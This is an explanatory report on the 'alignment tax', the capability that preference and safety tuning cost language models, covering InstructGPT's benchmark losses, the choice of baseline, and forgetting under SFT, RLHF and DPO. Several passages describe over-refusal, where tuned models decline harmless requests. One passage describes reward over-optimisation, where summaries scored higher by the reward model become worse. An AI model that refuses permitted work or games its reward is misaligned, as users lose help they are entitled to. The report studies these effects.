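# The alignment tax: does safety or preference tuning cost language models capability, and does the cost differ in reasoning, coding and other languages?

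## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developers train it to give answers people prefer or to refuse harmful requests. A language model is a neural network that writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and choosing one, over and over. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They then adjust it in several further stages, because a network that only continues text makes a poor assistant and seldom refuses dangerous requests. These stages change the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model uses the same weights to do algebra, write Python and write Portuguese, so the later training can make it easier to use but worse at algebra.

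Jan Leike (2022) pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developers in a competitive market have a reason to skip any training that weakens their product. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a rival.

### From base model to assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict each token in a text from the ones before it. Training rewards it only for putting high probability on the token that came next. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions.

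Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same reward but changes the text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the network to reproduce the answers token by token. This training rewards the network only for imitating those answers, not for producing different good ones.

Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of models to copy. People, or a judge model, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its training rewards it for giving the chosen answer the higher number. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its standard form the procedure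 maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ is an answer that the model has written. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

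The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.
$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the tuned model answers "yes" nine times in ten. The divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if tuning had changed nothing. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards any odd text that scores well. But the penalty covers only the prompts in $D$, so it does not directly protect abilities that those prompts never exercise.

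Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the probability of each answer is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term for the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the stored comparisons:

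$$
\text{DPO loss}=\text{average of }\;-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big).
$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is short for the log-ratio in the reward equation, the logarithm of answer $y$'s probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference. The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. As before, $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, which can happen because the preferred answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the two contributions in a common variant of DPO that divides each log-probability by the answer's length and adds an SFT term to keep the preferred answer likely. More than 96% of the gap came from making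 the rejected answers less likely.

Safety tuning changes the training data more than the method. Developers run SFT, DPO or RLHF on harmful prompts and treat a refusal, or some other safe reply, as the good answer. The model learns which requests to refuse from the examples, and if it also refuses harmless ones, this is called over-refusal.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, go through one more kind of training: reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, and the program compares its final answer with the known one or runs tests on its code. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and doesn't depend on human preferences. Developers may do safety tuning before this stage, after it or mixed in with it, and the order affects which earlier version of the model makes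 a fair comparison.

### A cost in time, then a cost in performance

The idea predates these measurements and began as a claim about development time. In a page that the EA Forum dates to February 2017, now on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and computing power, one building an aligned advanced AI with reasonable care and the other cutting every corner. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argued largely from ordinary engineering, where most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it does not explode, and NASA has paid about a hundred times the usual price per line for nearly bug-free code. His argument does not imply that the finished aligned system would be less capable.

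Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularized the idea in a talk in August 2019. He credited it to Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, which quotes his description of the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He saw a tension between making an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and making one that is competent, which brings the term much closer to a difference in ability. Christiano also distinguished two responses. Society can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading or coordinating the companies that would bear it, or researchers can reduce it by making capable methods easier to align. When he posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah commented that the scheme applied the tax only to alignment, not to the separate work of making AI competent.

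Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They gave the same models test questions with and without a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models markedly worse but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The paper's heading for this result was "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The comparison was unusually clean because the prompt changed and the weights did not. For the same reason, it could not show how training would affect capability, and the researchers warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce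 it.

By then people were using one phrase for several bills. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry lists developer time, extra computing and reduced performance, and cautions that the word "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money. Leike's division, written while he worked on alignment at OpenAI, is the most useful way to sort them:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline.
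- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a pretrained model and a releasable one. For GPT-3 it was about nine months, and reusable code and data later cut it to about three.

Running cost has no separate entry. Leike used it as a unit for the performance tax. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the old model's single answer, the tax is 100%. This conversion is attractive because it expresses the loss as a running cost. It works only if extra attempts recover the old performance and someone can tell which attempt is best, so it can't measure the loss of an ability that has disappeared entirely.

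The looser sense is still used under the name "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both the complexity of implementing a safety method and the damage to general capabilities, whereas *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the term for the reasoning performance that a model loses in safety tuning. From here on, this report uses "alignment tax" to mean only lost performance, because that is the only part that can be measured by testing the finished model.

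### Loss compared with what?

To turn the definition into a number, take a fixed set of tasks $D$, a score $S$, and two saved versions of one model:

$$
\text{tax}=S(\theta_{\text{baseline}};D)-S(\theta_{\text{tuned}};D).
$$

The baseline checkpoint is the model before the tuning in question. A positive result means a loss of capability, and a negative result means a gain. The formula measures behaviour on tests. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, wrote that nobody had formally characterised the tax, and proposed a definition based on the network's internals instead. This definition measures how much the direction of change that makes a model safer overlaps with the directions that carry its capabilities.

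The subtraction is trivial, but the choice of baseline is not. Here are invented scores, in per cent, for one model at three points in its training:

| Checkpoint | Word problems | Translation | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After SFT | 55 | 58 | 70 | 61 |
| After preference tuning | 50 | 55 | 75 | 60 |

The average tax is 40 − 60 = −20 points when measured from the base model, a large gain, and 61 − 60 = +1 point when measured from the SFT model, a small loss. On word problems alone, a gain of 10 points becomes a loss of 5. Both sets of figures are correct, but the first covers all training after pretraining, while the second isolates preference tuning. The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. Without the instruction-following column, the gain over the base model shrinks from 20 points to 2.5, and the loss from the SFT model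 grows from 1 point to 4.

Disputes about the alignment tax can arise from the choice of baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment has made nearly all leading models more capable, and gives as its example that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. That is true, but GPT-4 could still have lost some capability between its fine-tuned version and its release. Using an SFT model as the baseline can also hide a loss. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), SFT alone lowered the average score on a set of standard language tasks, and a study that started from such a model would miss that drop. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the SFT model as its baseline, which is reasonable for a paper about rewards, but its figures leave out any capability lost during SFT.

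Papers sometimes define the tax against one baseline and measure it against another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax with the formula above, using the pretrained model as the baseline, but its experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. After SFT and then DPO on safety data, the Llama model's score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, and from 71.1 to 69.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.9 to 26.9. These are sound measurements of how further safety training changed an already tuned model, but they don't measure the total change from the pretrained model.

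The right baseline is usually the checkpoint immediately before the tuning under study, with everything else held constant. Comparisons with a base model are harder because a base model usually needs a differently worded prompt to attempt the task at all, and wording affects scores. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of Lambada questions changed accuracy much more than their alignment prompt did.

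### Lost, hidden or refused

Even with a sound baseline, a lower score alone is not enough to tell what happened to the ability. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly before safety tuning and 60 afterwards. The tuning may have overwritten some of the model's chemistry knowledge, or the knowledge may remain but no longer be accessible through ordinary questions. The model may also be declining to answer when it recognises words such as "acid" and "synthesis".

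How quickly an ability returns with retraining can help show whether it was lost or only hidden. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one task and then on a second. Within 150 steps of training on the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half, where it should score near 100% if it had kept the knowledge and near zero if it had not. They concluded that the knowledge had survived, and called the effect spurious forgetting.

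*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recovered some forgotten facts without retraining on them. The model learned two sets of invented biographies and then trained only on new people, whose answers resembled those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift common to all the old facts inside the network, and subtracting that shift removed the collapse. The slow decline was real loss. Some knowledge in a model can therefore be hidden while other knowledge is lost, and the balance changes during training. The experiments tested recall of facts, and a skill such as proving theorems may behave differently.

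Strict scoring can also make a model appear to have lost an ability it still has. Yuan tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and asked it to extract a company's ticker, a section and a date from text in the style of financial filings. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6% by exact match, averaged over eight runs, and 98.8% when "1" and "Item 1" were counted as the same answer. On a second task, choosing one of five labels for a query, the model ended about 30 points below its SFT checkpoint even with the more lenient scoring.

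Refusals should be counted separately. Safety tuning is meant to make a model refuse requests for a weapon, so those refusals shouldn't be scored as a loss. But Leike classed refusals of legitimate requests, such as a harmless chemistry question, as a performance tax, even though the model could have answered and its ability may be unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reviews evidence from selected models that tuning changes refusals and style more readily than knowledge and reasoning, but notes that this does not prove the underlying reasoning is intact. A student with a chemistry question gets no help whether the model refuses or has lost the knowledge, but the developer's fix is different. Unnecessary refusals can be reduced by correcting the examples that taught the model when to refuse, while lost knowledge has to be taught again.

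## What did the first studies find in English summarisation and beyond it?

One of the first large tests of preference tuning was on summarising English posts from the discussion site Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose summarisation partly because it had no good automatic measure of quality. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the wording that a summary shares with one written by a person, and earlier studies had found that it tracked human judgement poorly. But people can easily read a short post and choose the better of two summaries, and RLHF needs such comparisons.

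Reddit also supplied examples for SFT, since users often add a summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) to long posts. The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens. They chose not to train on CNN/DailyMail, a better-known set of news articles, because a program can do very well on it by copying the first three sentences of each article.

RLHF improved summarisation. Labelers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of RLHF's lead over SFT came from writing longer summaries. The RLHF model of that size also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on them.

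The experiment did find that too much training against a reward model could harm summarisation itself. When the team loosened the KL penalty and trained harder against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked.

The study could not detect an alignment tax in other abilities because its evaluations covered only summaries, which were also what the training rewarded. These tests would have missed any decline in the model's French or algebra. Small errors also matter less in a summary, which one badly chosen word rarely ruins, than in a calculation, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

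### Better summaries, but nearly the same one each time

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, returned to the Reddit posts to see what else RLHF changes. They tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, with SFT and then RLHF. They also tested a third method, in which the SFT model wrote sixteen summaries and the reward model picked one, without further training. GPT-4 judged the summaries from each method against the human reference.

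RLHF beat SFT at summarising Reddit posts and also news articles, which the models had not trained on. Picking the best of sixteen summaries beat both methods. But all three did worse on news than on Reddit by a similar amount, so RLHF's lead on news was largely the lead it already had on Reddit. RLHF had a clearer advantage in a separate experiment on following instructions. Its performance dropped much less than SFT's on the least familiar prompts, which asked for several connected steps.

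The news result depends on using GPT-4 as the judge. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF model's summary over the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8% of the time. Human raters chose each model's summary over the reference 30% of the time. The check is too small to overturn the finding, but it offers little support for it.

Later work has also narrowed the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT with varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can outperform reinforcement learning when its data are well mixed. Neither result is about human preferences over summaries, but both suggest that poor SFT data can make SFT look worse than it is.

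Kirk and colleagues found a much larger effect on variety. They drew sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of each post differed in wording and in meaning. RLHF sharply reduced both. In parallel experiments with OPT, another family of open models, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's wording score was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, and its meaning score was 0.45 and 0.06. When the researchers compared single summaries of different posts, the two versions of that model scored the same. The RLHF version still wrote different summaries for different posts, but it wrote nearly the same summary every time for any one post.

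This lack of variety doesn't hurt a reader who wants one good summary, but it matters when a system draws many answers and keeps the best, because sixteen near-copies are little more useful than one answer. It also weakens Leike's idea of measuring lost performance by the number of extra attempts needed to make up for it, since extra attempts help only if they differ.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties reduced variety further and generally made the summaries worse, even though the penalty is meant to hold the model close to its more varied SFT version. Some of the lost variety is due to the particular form of RLHF used. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a modified form that raised the variety of Reddit summaries by 18% and 14% over standard RLHF in two small Llama models.

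### InstructGPT and the first clear losses

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended RLHF from one task to many. They tuned GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers and some written by labelers. Customers asked for stories, ideas, answers, rewrites and, in about 4% of cases, summaries. More than 96% of the data was in English. In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the answers of the largest tuned model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3.

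The researchers then gave the models standard language tests, and here several scores fell. They compared GPT-3 with two tuned versions. They called the first PPO, after proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that performs the reinforcement learning. The second, which became InstructGPT, also trained on some of GPT-3's original text during that stage. These are the scores at 175 billion parameters:

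| Test and measure | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L (0–1) | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.220 |
| French to English, zero-shot, BLEU (0–100) | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot, F1 (0–100) | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot, F1 (0–100) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot, accuracy (0–1) | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.807 |

A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, which are four passages with their questions for DROP and fifteen sentence pairs for translation, while a zero-shot prompt contains none.

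ROUGE-L scores a summary by the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, allowing gaps. The original table has separate rows for news articles and Reddit posts, but they are identical for all twelve models. One is almost certainly a copying error, so they count as one result.

BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation by counting shared runs of one to four words:

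$$
\text{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right).
$$

Here $p_n$ is the fraction of the translation's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the translation and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of translations that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph and should say so when the paragraph does not contain the answer. DROP questions are also about a passage, but answering them requires counting, sorting or simple arithmetic. Both benchmarks are scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. In HellaSwag, the model chooses among four continuations of a short scene, and accuracy is the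 fraction of scenes for which it chooses correctly.

The PPO model lost 14.8 BLEU points in translation, more than a third of GPT-3's score. It also lost almost a third of GPT-3's score on SQuADv2 and about a fifth on DROP. The smaller versions, with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, lost about ten BLEU points each. Adding pretraining data to the largest model's training recovered about 70% of the loss in translation, 78% on SQuADv2 and 74% on DROP, and raised its HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

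Other scores rose. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 56% to 70% with PPO alone and to 67% with PPO plus pretraining data. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of true and informative answers rose from 25% to 75% with PPO alone and to 69% with pretraining data added. An average over all the tests would therefore combine large gains with large losses, and a customer who used GPT-3 for translation would have had good reason to keep using it.

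The baseline in these comparisons is the pretrained GPT-3, so the losses cover SFT and reinforcement learning together. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the SFT model that PPO started from, so the two effects can't be separated directly. It does report a translation score of 36.90 for a different SFT model, which seems to suggest that reinforcement learning caused most of the loss, but that model trained for sixteen passes over the examples. PPO's starting model trained for only two and had 10% pretraining text mixed in, so even the PPO version without pretraining data had seen some of it during SFT.

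The tests were broader than in the summarisation work but still left large gaps. They included no programming benchmark and no mathematics beyond the arithmetic in DROP. The only translation test was from French into English, so it could not show whether the model had become worse at writing French. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a few prompts in other languages and some questions about code. InstructGPT often handled them better than GPT-3, although it answered a Swedish request for a story about a frog mostly in English. These were hand-picked examples rather than measurements. Later multilingual studies have tested many more languages.

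### How mixing in pretraining data works

To limit the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$
\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].
$$

In this term, $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to that text. The term grows when the model gives the passage a higher probability, so including it continues ordinary pretraining alongside RLHF.

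At each step, the training program calculates one change to the weights that would raise the reward and another that would improve prediction of the old text. It multiplies the second by $\gamma$, which was 27.8, and adds the two. If a change would raise the reward but worsen the model's prediction of French, the second part of the sum counteracts it, provided that the sample of old text contains some French. It doesn't counteract changes that raise the reward without harming prediction.

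The team used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model often got worse at predicting the pretraining text as training went on. An early trial with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long. Later remedies, such as averaging a model's weights from before and after tuning, avoid this extra training.

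Labelers liked the answers about as much with the pretraining data as without it. However, the TruthfulQA score fell from 75% to 69%, which suggests that mixing in pretraining data can also restore things the developers wanted to train away. This is unsurprising, since web text contains the misconceptions the test covers.

The researchers also tried a simpler fix, strengthening the KL penalty without adding pretraining data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty to 2.0, a hundred times its default, and measured divergence from the pretrained GPT-3. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

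The penalty applies only to the training prompts, and customers rarely ask reading questions such as which age group in a census paragraph is the second largest. The pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned. However, the team made this comparison only on its smallest model, using two tests.

The team chose $\gamma$ using SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recovery on those tests is partly a result of tuning to them. The ten BLEU points regained in translation are better evidence that the method protects abilities in general. Even so, the method may only slow the decline. When the team trained the small model for twice as long with the mix, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

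### Lost skill or a different way of answering?

As in Yuan's extraction task, some of InstructGPT's lost points may reflect a mismatch in wording rather than a lost skill. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If the model writes "It was the 25 to 44 group", its answer contains all three expected words but also four others, so a simple word-count F1 gives it 0.6 instead of 1. The evaluation also cut every answer at the first line break, so a reply that put an introductory line before the answer would have lost the answer itself.

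The DROP scores suggest that this kind of mismatch caused much of the loss on that test. Without examples, the model tuned with pretraining data scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 (15.23 against 27.53). With four solved passages in the prompt to show what an answer should look like, the gap shrank to 1.9 points. The examples may also have helped the model with the reasoning, but tuning had not erased most of the skill.

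The translation results give less support to this explanation. Fifteen sample translations reduced the PPO model's deficit only from 14.8 BLEU points to 13.4, so failure to recognise what output was wanted was not the only cause. On SQuADv2, examples reduced the deficit from 20.6 points to 17.8. The HellaSwag evaluation compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made endings. The model writes nothing, so extra words and line breaks cannot account for the 3.8-point drop there, though a change in which wording the model treats as likely might.

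BLEU could still exaggerate the translation loss, because it gives no credit for a good paraphrase. If the reference is "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly", the translation "My salary is decent, though hardly lavish" would score zero because it shares no words with the reference, though it means much the same. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark, lists this among the known faults of such measures. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) found that GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, used more varied wording than specialised translation systems and even than the human references. The gaps between the models were wide on BLEU but much smaller on BLEURT, a measure that uses a neural network. BLEU can fail badly outside English. In *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024), BLEU was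 far lower for the under-resourced languages than for English, although human raters found the text as good as human writing in both cases.

ROUGE has the same weakness, which makes InstructGPT's gain in summarisation uncertain as well. Stiennon and colleagues found that when labelers compared two summaries from SFT models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the RLHF model, the figure was only about 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE can also rise while a summary loses something that readers value. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLHF raised ROUGE-L from 35.8 to 36.8 while making the summaries' emotional tone much flatter. The study is small, and the tone became even flatter under a stronger KL penalty, which is odd because the penalty should keep the models close to the more expressive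 SFT version.

For Reddit summaries, the human comparisons make up for ROUGE's faults. InstructGPT's translations had no human comparisons, and the paper gives no error bars for BLEU because the scoring software did not report any. A drop of 14.8 points over 1,500 sentences is too large to dismiss as chance, but we don't know how much of it readers would have noticed. The recovery with pretraining data does not tell us, because practice on web text could restore both translation skill and the habit of phrasing things as a reference translator would. Bilingual readers could find out by comparing GPT-3's translations with the PPO model's, without knowing which model produced which.

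## Why would tuning cost capability at all?

The RLHF objective doesn't reward bad translation, so any translation skill that InstructGPT lost was a side effect. Researchers have proposed several ways such a loss could arise. Tuning may move a model so far from its earlier behaviour that old skills suffer. DPO may lower the probability of good answers as well as bad ones. A tuned model may have fewer different answers to try. Safety and the model's skills may also depend on the same internal directions, so that training can't change one without changing the other. Several of these could happen in the same model, but they need different remedies.

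### Drift from the earlier model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget when it learns a new task. They tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of versions under different settings, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, a test of Python programming.

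At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning versions kept nearly all of their old scores, while the SFT versions' old scores dropped considerably. The gap was widest for mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

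$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].
$$

This is convenient for developers, who can compute it during training without testing every old skill.

Training language models to completion hundreds of times is too expensive, so the team also ran the experiment on a small network. It learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34–58%, depending on how the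 team measured it. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%. The researchers attributed the rest to noise in their estimates, though real differences between training methods could also account for some of it.

The digit task also helps explain why reinforcement learning drifts less. Suppose that, given an even digit, the network assigns 30% probability to "4", 20% to "2", 10% to "8" and 40% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer the network produces, so it tends to keep their probabilities in proportion, ending near 50%, 33% and 17%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. An SFT dataset might label every even digit "8". Training on it also gives a perfect score, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

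Shenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. Neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions. The theorem also measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, with the tuned model first, as in the digit example. In the miniature, divergence measured this way predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

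SFT can drift just as little if its example answers are chosen to keep the model close to its starting point. In the small network, SFT on the correct labels that minimized drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers, with no training against wrong ones, kept old skills about as well as the full method. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like SFT. The advantage therefore came from training on-policy, on answers the model had just produced. If this carries over to preference tuning, RLHF should reduce capability less than DPO on a fixed dataset.

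Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and also checked mathematics and two safety tests for forgetting. In most cases, removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

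They also found a simple case in which SFT forgets less. They represented a model's answers as a single bell curve and trained it towards a new target. By the time it had learned the target, the curve had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old answers under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When they used two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the loss was 0.12 under SFT, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. A language model with many separate skills probably resembles the two-curve case more closely, but the simulation is much simpler than a real network.

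Both studies rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people like. A right-or-wrong reward provides no further training signal once a model always answers correctly. A reward model's scores usually have no such ceiling, and Stiennon's team found that summaries kept changing and got worse as training pushed the scores higher. RLHF can therefore move a model well past the nearest good solution, which may be why InstructGPT's PPO version lost so much capability despite training on-policy.

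Another InstructGPT result is harder to reconcile with the drift account. Even raising the KL penalty a hundredfold did not fully restore the smallest model's reading scores. If drift on the training prompts determined the loss in scores, a penalty that heavy should have prevented nearly all of the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why drift on a new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models. Size did not help within the range they tried, as Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old skills when trained on chemistry with SFT.

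### What DPO does to the probabilities

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability. Because probabilities must add up to one, other answers then become more likely. This is harmless if those answers are paraphrases of the preferred one, but sometimes they mean the opposite.

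The researchers showed this with single prompts and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were variants such as a lower-case "yes".

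The explanation lies in how a model scores words. Its last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token has a matching list of weights. The token's score is the sum of the products. Suppose that one number in the hidden state tracks agreement, and that its weight is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for the more emphatic "Never", while "No" and "Never" have identical weights everywhere else. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction in which their weights differ: −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. If the number rises by 1, the scores and probabilities might change like this:

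| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 67% | 1 | 47% |
| Never | 1 | 24% | −1 | 6% |
| Yes | 0 | 9% | 1 | 47% |

After DPO, "No" is 7.4 times as likely as "Never", up from 2.7 times, as intended. But the probability of "Yes" has risen from 9% to 47%. The more similar the two answers are in meaning, the more of that meaning cancels out in the subtraction, and what remains can point almost anywhere.

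Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route, which they call the squeezing effect. It comes from pushing down an answer that was already unlikely. Let $z$ be the list of token scores, $p$ the probabilities they produce, and $e_y$ a list with a 1 for the rejected token $y$ and 0 everywhere else. In a simplified model, one downward push of size $\eta$ gives

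$$
z' = z+\eta\,(p-e_y).
$$

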